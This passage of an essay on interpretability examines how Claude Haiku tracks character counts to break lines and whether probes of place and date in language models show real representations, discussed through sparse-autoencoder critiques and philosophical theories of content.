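(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

The similarity is 1 for identical angles, falls to 0 at 72 degrees and −0.25 at 108, then rises to 0.2 for angles on opposite sides of the circle. Gurnee and colleagues found the same rise and fall, which they call ringing, between Haiku's states for different counts. The code is therefore graded only over short distances. Neighbouring counts have similar states, but a distant count may have a less similar state than one even farther away. This matters little to a process that only has to find the best match, and attention greatly amplifies the difference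 between a high score and a middling one.

To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers first removed its dimensions from the activations. The effect was large only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise experiment, they changed the count at the end of the aluminium prompt. They subtracted the average state for 42 characters and added the average for another count, *c*:

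new state = old state − average for 42 + average for *c*

Doing this within the six dimensions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Unlike the probe result alone, this is evidence that the model uses the information in those dimensions.

### Comparing the count with the width

The model has to infer the line width from the lines above. At each line break, its activations carry a second count, the length of the line that just ended. The study does not establish how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines, for instance whether it takes the longest.

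A few attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare the two counts. How strongly a head attends to an earlier position depends on how well the current state and the earlier one line up after the head transforms them. Before the transformation, the states for count and width are not well aligned. Gurnee and colleagues report a highest cosine similarity of about 0.25, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. After a boundary head transforms them, each count lines up almost perfectly with a width slightly greater than itself. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

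A simplified version shows why this needs a curve. Suppose each character moves the state one degree around a circle, and a head turns the count forward by 11 degrees before comparing it with the width. Its score is then

cos(width − count − 11°)

which is highest when 11 characters remain. If count and width were each a single number on a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and 71 × 80 is not a peak of anything. The product just keeps growing with either number.

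One head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain. In the same example, the head's score peaks at 11 characters remaining, so it is equal for 5 and 17. One of Haiku's boundary heads cannot distinguish 5 from 17 for this reason. Other heads peak at different distances from the end of the line, and the sum of the heads' outputs lies along a curve, mostly in two dimensions, with a different point for each number of characters remaining.

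The boundary heads respond to the relation between a count and a width, so that relation could have content on Shea's definition, like the relation between two firing rates in the vibration task. The heads' output is also a separate vehicle, which was harder to find in the monkeys. When the researchers replaced the state for characters remaining but not the count or the width, the prediction of a line break changed. That state could therefore be wrong even if the count and the width were right.

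### Does the next word fit?

Whether to break the line depends on the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word. About nine tenths of the way through the network, the states for these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so they interfere little with each other, and a single weighted sum can subtract one from the other. In the example with a width of 80, 9 characters remain and the space and next word need 11, so the result is −2 and the word does not fit.

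Gurnee and colleagues drew a flat boundary between the average states for words that fit and words that don't, and tested it on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it should not, the boundary would rank them correctly 91% of the time. Some of its errors occur because the model predicts the wrong word. The researchers acknowledge that words of several tokens must require a more complicated mechanism, which they did not find.

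### How a dictionary divides a curve

Before they turned to curves, the researchers tried probes and interventions, with little success because they did not know which quantities to look for. For example, they had not thought to separate the current count from the line width. A sparse dictionary helped them identify the right quantities.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual reasoning behind these methods. A network may deal with many more properties than it has activations, and it can do so if each property has its own direction and only a few occur at once. The method therefore tries to describe each list of activations **x** as a sum of a few directions from a long list, the dictionary:

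**x** ≈ z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is a direction, and each z says how much of it is present, which is never less than zero. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns the directions, and the rule for finding the amounts, by minimising the average over many inputs of

(squared error of the sum) + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The second term penalises descriptions that use many directions at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The autoencoder learns the directions without being given properties to look for, and researchers then label each one by inspecting the inputs on which it is active. The dictionary for Haiku came from a related method and had 10 million features.

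Dictionary learning began in neuroscience as a model of how cells in the visual system process images. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new edition of a 2024 study of an earlier Claude model, notes that the neurons used to be the sparse factors that explained the data, whereas now the activations are the data and the features are inferred from them. So a feature is a hypothesis about the network, and the amounts z are numbers that the autoencoder computes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls the entries "latents" until someone has shown that they match features of the model itself.

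Ten features in Haiku's dictionary track the character count. Each feature's activity rises and falls over a range of counts, and the ranges overlap, so two features are usually active at once. At 42 characters in the aluminium prompt, one active feature covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other roughly 45 to 65, though the second evidently starts responding a little before 45. The ranges get wider as the count grows, as they do for the brain's number cells.

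The number of features, ten, depends partly on the method. A single direction can only be present in a greater or smaller amount, so it traces a straight ray, and a curve needs several directions. The penalty then favours having more of them. For example, if states lie on a circle of radius 1 and four features point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, a state at 45 degrees needs 0.71 of each of two features, a total of 1.41. With a fifth feature pointing at 45 degrees, it would need a total of only 1.

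| Features spaced evenly round the circle | Largest total needed for any state |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 1.005 |

Each doubling of the number of features lowers the loss by less, but still lowers it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained autoencoders on points around a circle and found that covering the circle with more features slightly reduced their loss. It warns that a dictionary might use features this way and leave rarer properties with none. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that several kinds of autoencoder also split curves in language models, such as one for years, into local, overlapping features. Only the whole group of features preserved a curve's shape.

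### Ten labels or one graded code

Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The features, with the amount of each, closely reproduce the average states for all 150 counts. But people usually report a feature by its label, which leaves out information the model needs.

Suppose one feature is labeled "35 to 55 characters" and another "45 to 65". Suppose also that at 48 characters the first is active at 0.7 and the second at 0.3, and that at 52 these amounts are reversed. The same two labels apply at both counts. If the limit is 60 characters, a space and an eight-letter word fit after 48 characters, making 57, but not after 52, where they would make 61. Only the relative amounts of the two features distinguish the case where the line continues from the case where it breaks. As with number cells that have preferred numbers, no single feature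 identifies the count.

Shea describes how a network could instead contain symbols of the kind that make up a nominal code. For example, a layer's possible states might fall into ten regions, with later layers responding differently to each region but identically to every state within it. A probe might still find differences inside a region, such as a direction along which the states vary with size. On his account, those differences mean nothing, because nothing in the network responds to them.

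If the ten count features marked ten such regions, moving the state from 46 to 48 within one region would never affect a line break. The model's accuracy is evidence against this, since regions 20 characters wide would be too coarse to determine whether a word fits. The boundary heads are also evidence against it, because they slide the whole curve along itself. This applies one transformation to all the counts, just as one mechanism handles all the bees' dances. The experiment that replaced 42 with other counts comes close to Shea's test. To complete it, one would check that the probability of a line break changes smoothly within a single feature's range and doesn't jump where one feature takes over from the next.

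A difference between two character counts may matter only in certain contexts. If the line limit is 80 characters, a count of 10 rather than 12 doesn't affect the next break. With a limit of 15, a space and a four-letter word fit after 10 characters but not after 12. An experimenter therefore has to vary the width as well as the count before concluding that later layers ignore a difference, or that the model treats the two counts as one symbol.

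The content also has limited precision. Probes that had to pick one of the 150 counts after the second layer were typically off by about five characters, so an early state is better described as "about 42" than "exactly 42". Later layers make the estimate more precise.

Shea allows for mixtures, such as a network that has a separate region for each category of object but also uses the position within a region to represent an object's size. The end of Haiku's computation may be a mixture too. Some late features are active only when the expected word is too long for the line. If everything after them responded the same way whether the excess was one character or five, the state would represent only that the word does not fit, even if a probe could still recover the size of the excess.

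### Three doubts about features

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary, and a different size could divide the activations differently. Gurnee and colleagues compared several sizes and found count features with very similar ranges in each, including the gradual widening. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the division because the count cannot go below zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that the most common features should persist as a dictionary grows, while larger dictionaries add rarer ones.

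This is a good answer to the worry that a larger dictionary would divide the curve ever more finely, but it doesn't show that the network itself uses the ten ranges as units. The same curve and the same kind of penalty might produce the same division every time, whatever the later layers do with it. Three of the features also cover the same range, about 20 to 45 characters, but one responds at any line width, one mainly on wide lines, and one mainly when the line is nearly full, so "20 to 45 characters" would be an incomplete label for the last two. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, if two properties always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them. The same problem arises in separating force from depth in the touch neuron.

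A more radical doubt is whether features provide any information about learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. Another language model wrote a label for each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in further examples were ones that activated the feature. In the larger models, the labels for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. Labels for a control network, in which the same token had a different random input each time it appeared, scored near chance.

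A likely reason is that a random network scrambles its input but keeps the information in it. If a rare word enters as a distinctive list of numbers, it will leave most layers as another distinctive list, which an autoencoder can find. The features of the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those of trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that good average scores do not show that a trained model's features reflect anything it has learned, not that those features are meaningless.

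The count features are not just detectors for particular words, since the same word can occur anywhere in a line. That reply is incomplete, because an untrained network might still carry some information about position, much as untrained vision networks have units tuned to number. But a network with random parameters does not break lines in the right places, so its count has no successful behaviour to explain. Haiku does break lines in the right places, and changing its count changes where it breaks them.

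Korznikov and colleagues tested the dictionaries learned by four types of autoencoder on artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known features with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types found only the most common 7 to 9% of features, although these autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. This is less worrying for character counts, which apply to nearly every token in text with fixed-width lines, than for something a model seldom encounters.

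On real activations, autoencoders with partly random features did nearly as well as fully trained ones. Their labels scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders, and on a test of editing the model's behaviour they scored 0.73 against 0.72. One of these baselines could still learn a good deal, though. Its directions could move until their cosine similarity to their random starting points fell to 0.8, which is far enough for a direction to have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. Even so, the result means that if a feature passes the usual tests, that is weak evidence that the network has it.

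The last doubt is about how features get their labels. People and programs commonly label a feature by reading the examples on which it is most active and summarising what they have in common. When Gurnee and colleagues did this, they saw dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks and could not tell them apart. The differences became clear only when they plotted the features' activity on text with controlled line widths. One group of features, for instance, represented how much room was left when the previous line ended. Someone reading only the examples would probably have labelled these features "line break". That label omits the remaining room, which is useful information because the next word must have been too long to fit.

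The examples that activate a feature most strongly are especially misleading for a graded code, because they show where the feature peaks but omit the slopes on either side, where small differences in the count change its activity most. A tuning curve shows both the peak and the slopes. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on freely available models, compares position features with their automatic labels and uses the mismatches to show how such labelling fails. It also finds that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

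### Two stray characters

If the count has content, it should sometimes be wrong. A misplaced line break doesn't show that the count was wrong, because the model may have counted correctly but predicted a shorter word. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for inputs that would disturb the count itself, and they compare these inputs to visual illusions.

The researchers noticed that some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attended to the characters @@ instead. These characters occur in git diffs, which list changes to computer code, and where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break. The researchers then inserted @@ into the aluminium prompt, keeping the length of the line the same. The heads now attended to @@ as well as to the line break, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a new line, which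 had a probability of 0.79 without it.

Inserting any two odd characters might have this effect, so they tried 180 pairs. Most made a line break somewhat less or more likely but left it as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction much more, and nearly all of these, such as >> and }}, look like pieces of code. The pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to be more disruptive.

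Another possible explanation is that pieces of code make the model treat the passage as something other than fixed-width prose, so it would not need to break the line even if it had counted correctly. But the illusion also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. If one of them contained @@, the answer depended on how much text came after those characters. When that part alone was longer than the other text, the model correctly chose the other text as shorter. This is expected if the count restarts at @@, but a change in the kind of text would not explain it.

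On Shea's account, the restarted count would be a misrepresentation when a stray @@ appears in ordinary prose. The content there would be the number of characters that count towards the line's limit, because the state has to track that number for the model to succeed. The characters before the @@ still count, so a state that leaves them out is wrong. The disjunction problem arises again here, because one could say that the state means "characters since the line break or since @@", which would make it correct both in diffs and in the altered prompt. A function-based theory has a reasonable answer. Restarting at @@ presumably survived training because it helped to predict text in diffs, but in ordinary prose it only makes the prediction worse.

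It is less clear which state is wrong. The heads that @@ diverted normally attend from one line break to another, so they may measure the width of earlier lines rather than count the characters in the current one. An underestimate of either could change the prediction. An experiment of the kind Harding proposed for suspected errors could settle this, using the researchers' own methods. One would insert @@, read both quantities from the activations, correct them one at a time, and see which correction restores the predicted line break.

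## Places and dates in language models

Researchers can check the character count in the previous section against the model's input, because the number of characters in a line is a fact about the text. They usually can't check Cairo's latitude this way, because it is a fact about the world that most texts mentioning Cairo don't give. If they can still read the latitude from a model's activations, the activations might represent where Cairo is, or they might reflect only the words that people tend to use near "Cairo".

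### Probes for latitude and year

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and from the smaller Pythia models. They used versions of Llama-2 trained only to predict text. They collected the names of places with known coordinates, and of people, artworks and news stories with known dates. They ran each name through a model, saved the activations at the name's last token and fitted a linear probe to predict the coordinates or the date. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for, on names not used to fit it.

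| Names | Number | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books (1950 to 2020) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
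| *New York Times* headlines (2010 to 2020) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Non-linear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes noticeably worse.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could succeed even if the activations contained only a label for each country. It could assign each label the coordinates of that country's centre, putting every French town in the middle of France. The probe, rather than the model, would then have learned the geography. To test this, they left out whole countries when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the share of predictions that fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did, which would average 0.5 by chance.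 For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. Leaving out boroughs of New York raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from chance. Leaving out centuries barely changed it. The probes tended to put missing countries in the right relative positions but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own code for location, since it might instead have labels for regions that cross borders.

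Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose activity varied with location or date, and they altered the activity of some of them in the smallest Llama-2 model. When they fixed a "time neuron" at different values, the model changed the decade it gave for a famous song, a film and a book. Switching off one "space neuron" made the model worse at predicting climate codes, such as the one for tropical savanna. Latitude and climate vary together, so this neuron could encode either. Another space neuron mattered most for predicting the word "Europe", as in a sentence about Mount Etna, but that prediction requires only a label for the continent. Gurnee and Tegmark regard the neurons as very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. The interventions support the weaker conclusion that some neurons tuned to place or time affect the model's predictions of related words.

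### Maps from word counts

Places near each other tend to appear in the same texts, along with the same rivers, languages and foods. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities using only data on which words occur together. Gurnee and Tegmark object that such studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They also cite later work by Louwerse and Nick Benesh, who found the spatial structure of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

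In an invented example, towns A, B, C and D lie in that order along a road, and writers mention two towns together more often the closer they are. A method that learns word vectors compresses a table of such associations into a few numbers for each word. It fits these numbers so that multiplying two words' numbers pairwise and adding the products roughly recovers the words' association.

| Town | Association with A, B, C and D | First number | Second number |
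| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| B | 2, 3, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| D | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.1 | −1.2 |

For A and C, this gives (1.1 × 1.5) − (1.2 × 0.5) = 1.05, close to the 1 in the table. The method received no positions, but the second number falls steadily from one end of the road to the other, and a linear probe could use it to predict where a town lies. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the more general result that if a continuous variable drives how often words occur together, a linear probe can recover that variable from the word vectors.

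Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied this idea to Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of places and historical figures. He replaced the model's activations with static word vectors, lists of numbers that stay the same whatever sentence a word is in. For a name of several words, he averaged their vectors. He also tried static entity vectors, each tied to one Wikipedia article, so that two people with the same name have different vectors. The table compares them on the names that had an entity vector.

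| Source of the numbers | R² for latitude | Correlation for latitude within countries | Median error for places (km) | R² for year of death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.21 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.36 | 758 | 0.82 |

Some of the words behind these results are easy to interpret. Names of eastern places had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and names of southern places had vectors closer to those of words such as "dengue".

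Barenholtz argues that most of the language models' advantage lies in putting places in the right country and people in the right century, and that richer word associations could do the same. Assigning each place the average coordinates of its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude, better than Llama-2's probe. On a larger set of names, the Llama-2 probe had a median error of 95 years for year of death, and it hardly ordered people within a century.

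The language models do better in this comparison than these figures suggest. The entity vectors match Pythia on R², but their median error for places is twice as large, and they are given the identity of each place, which a language model has to work out from the name. The low correlation within countries also depends on how the probe was fitted. About 96% of the variation in latitude lies between countries, so a probe that minimises total error gains little from ordering places inside them. When Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a country label could predict and fitted a new probe to the rest, the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore seems to carry information about position inside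 a country that these word vectors lack.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probe accounted for three quarters of the variation in the publication dates of headlines from 2010 to 2020. A code that only sorted things into centuries could not have done this. The names of politicians in the news change from year to year, so word associations might explain this result too. Barenholtz did not test the headlines or the artworks.

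His test that left out whole continents is harder for defenders of a world map to explain. When he left out each continent in turn, the probes on both language models and on the static vectors did worse than always predicting the average coordinates. For Europe, Llama-2's median error in latitude was 34 degrees, roughly the difference in latitude between London and Timbuktu. If one linear scale for latitude covered the whole world, a probe fitted to four continents should work on the fifth. Llama-2 did slightly better on dates, with an R² of 0.19 when whole periods were left out, while the static vectors scored below zero.

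A model could still have a graded code even if a linear probe fails on a new continent. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that a model locates a named place by combining nearby reference points at several scales, from continents to neighbourhoods. Such a code would resemble the overlapping count features in Haiku, and could be orderly within each region without a single axis for latitude. Larger models might also do better, since Barenholtz tested none larger than Llama-2-7B.

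### Words as evidence about places

As Barenholtz concludes, passing a probe on new place names is weak evidence that a model has anything beyond word associations, since static vectors pass it too. He says that his results don't show that language models lack models of the world. He recommends that researchers report the same comparison with static vectors whenever they decode a property from a language model.

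A language model learns about places from word statistics, but its states could still represent the places themselves, with the statistics serving as evidence. Any system that learns about distant things has to learn through something nearer. The visual system works out where objects are from patterns of light, and few people conclude that it represents only light. Similarly, someone who has read many Russian novels may know that Kazan is east of Moscow even if none of the books gave the direction.

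The comparison with vision isn't enough to show that the model's codes represent places and dates, though. Visual states guide actions, which can fail if the states are wrong. To make the same case for a language model, researchers need to find something it does with its place or date codes whose success depends on where things are or when they happened.

### Do the answers depend on the coordinates?

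Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on the spatial codes of two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and concluded that the models use an internal model of space. In the main experiment, as described by the philosopher Iwan Williams in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the researchers used a probe to push a city's activations away from the state that matched its true coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards that state helped only slightly. This is evidence that the models used something the probe had found, but it may not have been coordinates, since naming a country does not require them and damaging a country label would have the same effect.

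Later studies found more precise codes without always showing that a model uses them. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted the coordinates of Manhattan street intersections from a network's features, with an R² of 0.988 on intersections left out of the fitting. The R² was about 0.5 for an untrained network of the same design. The paper notes that this does not show that the network uses the coordinates, and bases its case for causal use of spatial information on a separate mechanism, which it calls a goal compass.

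There is better evidence that models use the information they encode about years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) gave the model OLMo2-7B openings such as "In 1850, there", where the year determines whether the next verb should be in the past or future tense. Replacing one year's state with another's along a small set of directions in the activations could change the tense. In early layers, a replacement state taken from a four-digit number that was not a date also worked, over 90% of the time, so the state there may represent a number that looks like a year. Choosing the tense also requires only separating past from future, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the order of years within the past.

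Deeper layers may represent years differently from early ones. *The Other Mind* (2025) compared ten models and found that early layers arrange years by the logarithm of the number, while deeper layers add an arrangement based on distance from a reference year. If that arrangement used the logarithm of the distance from 2025, the states for 2020 and 2015 would be one doubling apart, because those years are 5 and 10 years away. The states for 1020 and 1015 would be less than a hundredth of a doubling apart, although they would be further apart than the recent pair on a logarithmic scale of the numbers themselves. An arrangement around the present fits a code for how long ago something happened better than a code for numerals, but the only evidence here is the geometry of the states.

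Language models' answers about places fit a coarse code. *GPSBench* (2026) found that models did well at matching coordinates to countries, but no model exceeded 25% accuracy for cities. Given a city's name and latitude, the models gave the longitude to within a tenth of a degree only 8.3% of the time on average. Moving the coordinates by between 10 metres and a kilometre did not change the models' accuracy, which the researchers take as evidence of general geographic knowledge rather than memorised pairs. But a kilometre is small compared with most cities, so a model that recalled the nearest memorised point could pass the same test.

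*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models locations either as coordinates written in text or in a continuous code designed to reflect distance. With textual coordinates, models recalled places in the training data well, while the continuous code improved their descriptions of places in regions withheld from training. Shea claims this advantage for organised families. But the experimenters supplied the code, so the result doesn't show that a model builds one from ordinary text.

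### What gives the states their function

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument that text alone cannot provide content about the world. They imagine an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers one of the islanders itself. It can reply to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut. On their view, a model trained only on text is in the same position.

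Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, disagree. They survey several theories of representation and argue that language models meet the main conditions of each. Some of these theories require a history of selection, and they argue that training provides one because it shapes the network's states as evolution shapes an animal's. They consider a model's errors ordinary misrepresentation.

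Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could read the state of the board from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%. They consider the worry that the activations might contain only the list of moves, and that the probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from the moves. This resembles the worry about country labels, and researchers can address it by changing the activations and checking whether the network's predicted moves fit the changed board. But the moves in Othello completely determine the board, unlike the words in a text, which do not determine where Cairo is. The example therefore shows how to establish that a network uses the information a probe reads, but it helps less with whether content can reach beyond the text.

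Williams also allows for content about the world, but he ties the standard of success to the kind of training. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, few people hear about it, and a model still gives "Warsaw" as the capital. The answer is as successful as before if the model's task is to predict likely text, but wrong if its task is to name the capital. Pre-training supports describing the task as prediction, because it adjusts the network only according to which token came next. Later tuning can reward answers because human raters judge them to be true, which supports describing the task as naming the capital. According to Williams, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière draw a similar conclusion about the two kinds of training in "The Vector Grounding Problem", their 2023 paper on how a network's vectors could be about anything outside the network.

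One difficulty is that raters can reward only what they believe. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would go on rewarding "Warsaw", so tuning might seem to give the model the function of agreeing with them. Defenders of a function-based theory can reply that raters usually reward an answer because it is true, and that this explains why tuning established the disposition to give it. The reply is weaker where raters share a mistake or prefer pleasant answers. A second difficulty is that Gurnee and Tegmark found their codes in models that had not yet been tuned. If tuning gives such states a function concerning the world, it can do so without changing their geometry, and a probe would not detect the difference.

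Williams does not rule out worldly content in a model trained only to predict text. Such a model might work out the true capital as a step in predicting what a person with poor geography would write. To test for this, he proposes adjusting the activations to match either the facts or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. The test needs cases where the facts and the word statistics differ. For example, "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". For coordinates, an experimenter could use neighbouring towns on either side of a closed border, which writers may seldom mention together. If the model was only pre-trained, performance should mean how well it predicts text. Williams points out that Chen and colleagues instead scored their models on the true answers, and did not compare real distances with word statistics.

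Yetman deliberately leaves open whether language models represent features of text or of the world. Besides information and use, he also requires robust behaviour related to the represented feature. A paper map carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but a traveller does nothing related to ink, so the map does not represent the ink. These conditions concern what a state does now rather than its history. If an engineer used a place code to choose delivery routes, that later use could count without any new training. But because Yetman rejects Harding's condition on misrepresentation, he would need a further standard to say that a route failed because the code was false.

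*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) takes a stricter position. It distinguishes statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, from states that a system uses according to what they are about. For the second kind, an error must be a failure within the system's own organisation, not just a mismatch that an observer notices. The presupposition problem is that existing theories, including function-based ones, explain how such states work by assuming a system that already represents things. On this view, citing a network's training does not yet explain how its encodings would first acquire content of the second kind. Wu offers no replacement theory and does not claim that language models lack such content.

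Wu's condition on error seems too strong as a general test. On most function-based theories, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake even if nothing in the frog registers it. But the distinction between encoding and use applies directly to the place probes. If only a researcher reads a latitude from the model's activity, it is at most a statistical encoding, however accurate.

### Places and claims about them

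A state may represent a place without representing any proposition about it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes finding a system's concepts from finding its propositions, which can be true or false. In his example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a code for Paris might be active both when a model reads "The treaty was signed in Paris" and when it reads "The treaty was not signed in Paris". A location probe could give the same coordinates for both sentences, and so would not reveal whether the model represents the treaty as signed there.

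A probe also does not show whether a proposition is part of the system's model of the world, one of its goals, or an assumption made for the sake of argument. If a prompt asks a model to imagine that Paris is in Italy, a state that places Paris near Rome need not be an error.

Chalmers does not require content to be structured like a sentence. He allows that a mouse's map-like representation of places can be true or false, so a code that assigns Paris a position might have the content that Paris is there. To support this, researchers would have to show that the model uses the position as that of Paris, for instance to answer questions about the city. They could then vary the prompt between assertion, denial and supposition to test whether the model uses the position as a fact or only as a supposition.

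### Is there a map?

When Gurnee and Tegmark plot the probe's predictions, continents appear in recognisable positions. But the plot combines thousands of states from separate inputs, and the model may never compare these states with each other, just as no bee compares two dances. If it doesn't, the codes would not be a map in Shea's sense.

Some evidence suggests that language models respond to relations between states. Williams discusses experiments by Jack Merullo and colleagues, who extracted a vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to the state for China tended to produce "Beijing", although the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that the model might compute the offset between the states for France and Paris and apply it to Poland. If so, the relation between two states would affect the answer, but it would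 stand for "capital of" rather than a distance or direction.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing spatial relations, though its prompts describe arrangements of objects, not geography. The researchers used a probe to find spatial directions in the model's activations, pushed the activations along them, and asked the model where an object was. The answer matched the push 74.3% of the time. They suggest that "in front of" was harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens, while relations such as "left of" correspond more closely to a single direction. The push may therefore have made a particular phrase more likely without moving an object within a represented scene.

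If models compared codes for dates, they should be able to order any two events that they can date. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could tell if one event happened before another. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Jamba 1.5 were right only about half the time. The other models did better when the events were further apart, but even at gaps of 30 or 100 years the largest improvement was GPT-4's, at 26%. The researchers contrast this with the models' success at dating events. The result shows that a model can date events without reliably comparing their dates, though these models are from 2023 and 2024 and newer ones may do better.

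An experimenter could test whether a model compares the positions of two places by asking it whether Reno or Los Angeles is further west. Reno is, although Nevada as a whole is east of California, so a code that only sorted cities by state would give the wrong answer. A correct answer would not be enough, because a model could have memorised this well-known piece of trivia. The experimenter would also have to move Reno's code east in small steps until the model's answer changed to Los Angeles. Moving the code for Los Angeles east should then move that switching point east by the same amount. If the point stayed where it was, the model would be using Reno's position without comparing it with that of Los Angeles. None of the studies described here included this experiment, so they do not show whether any computation in these models depends on the distance or direction between the codes for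 two places.
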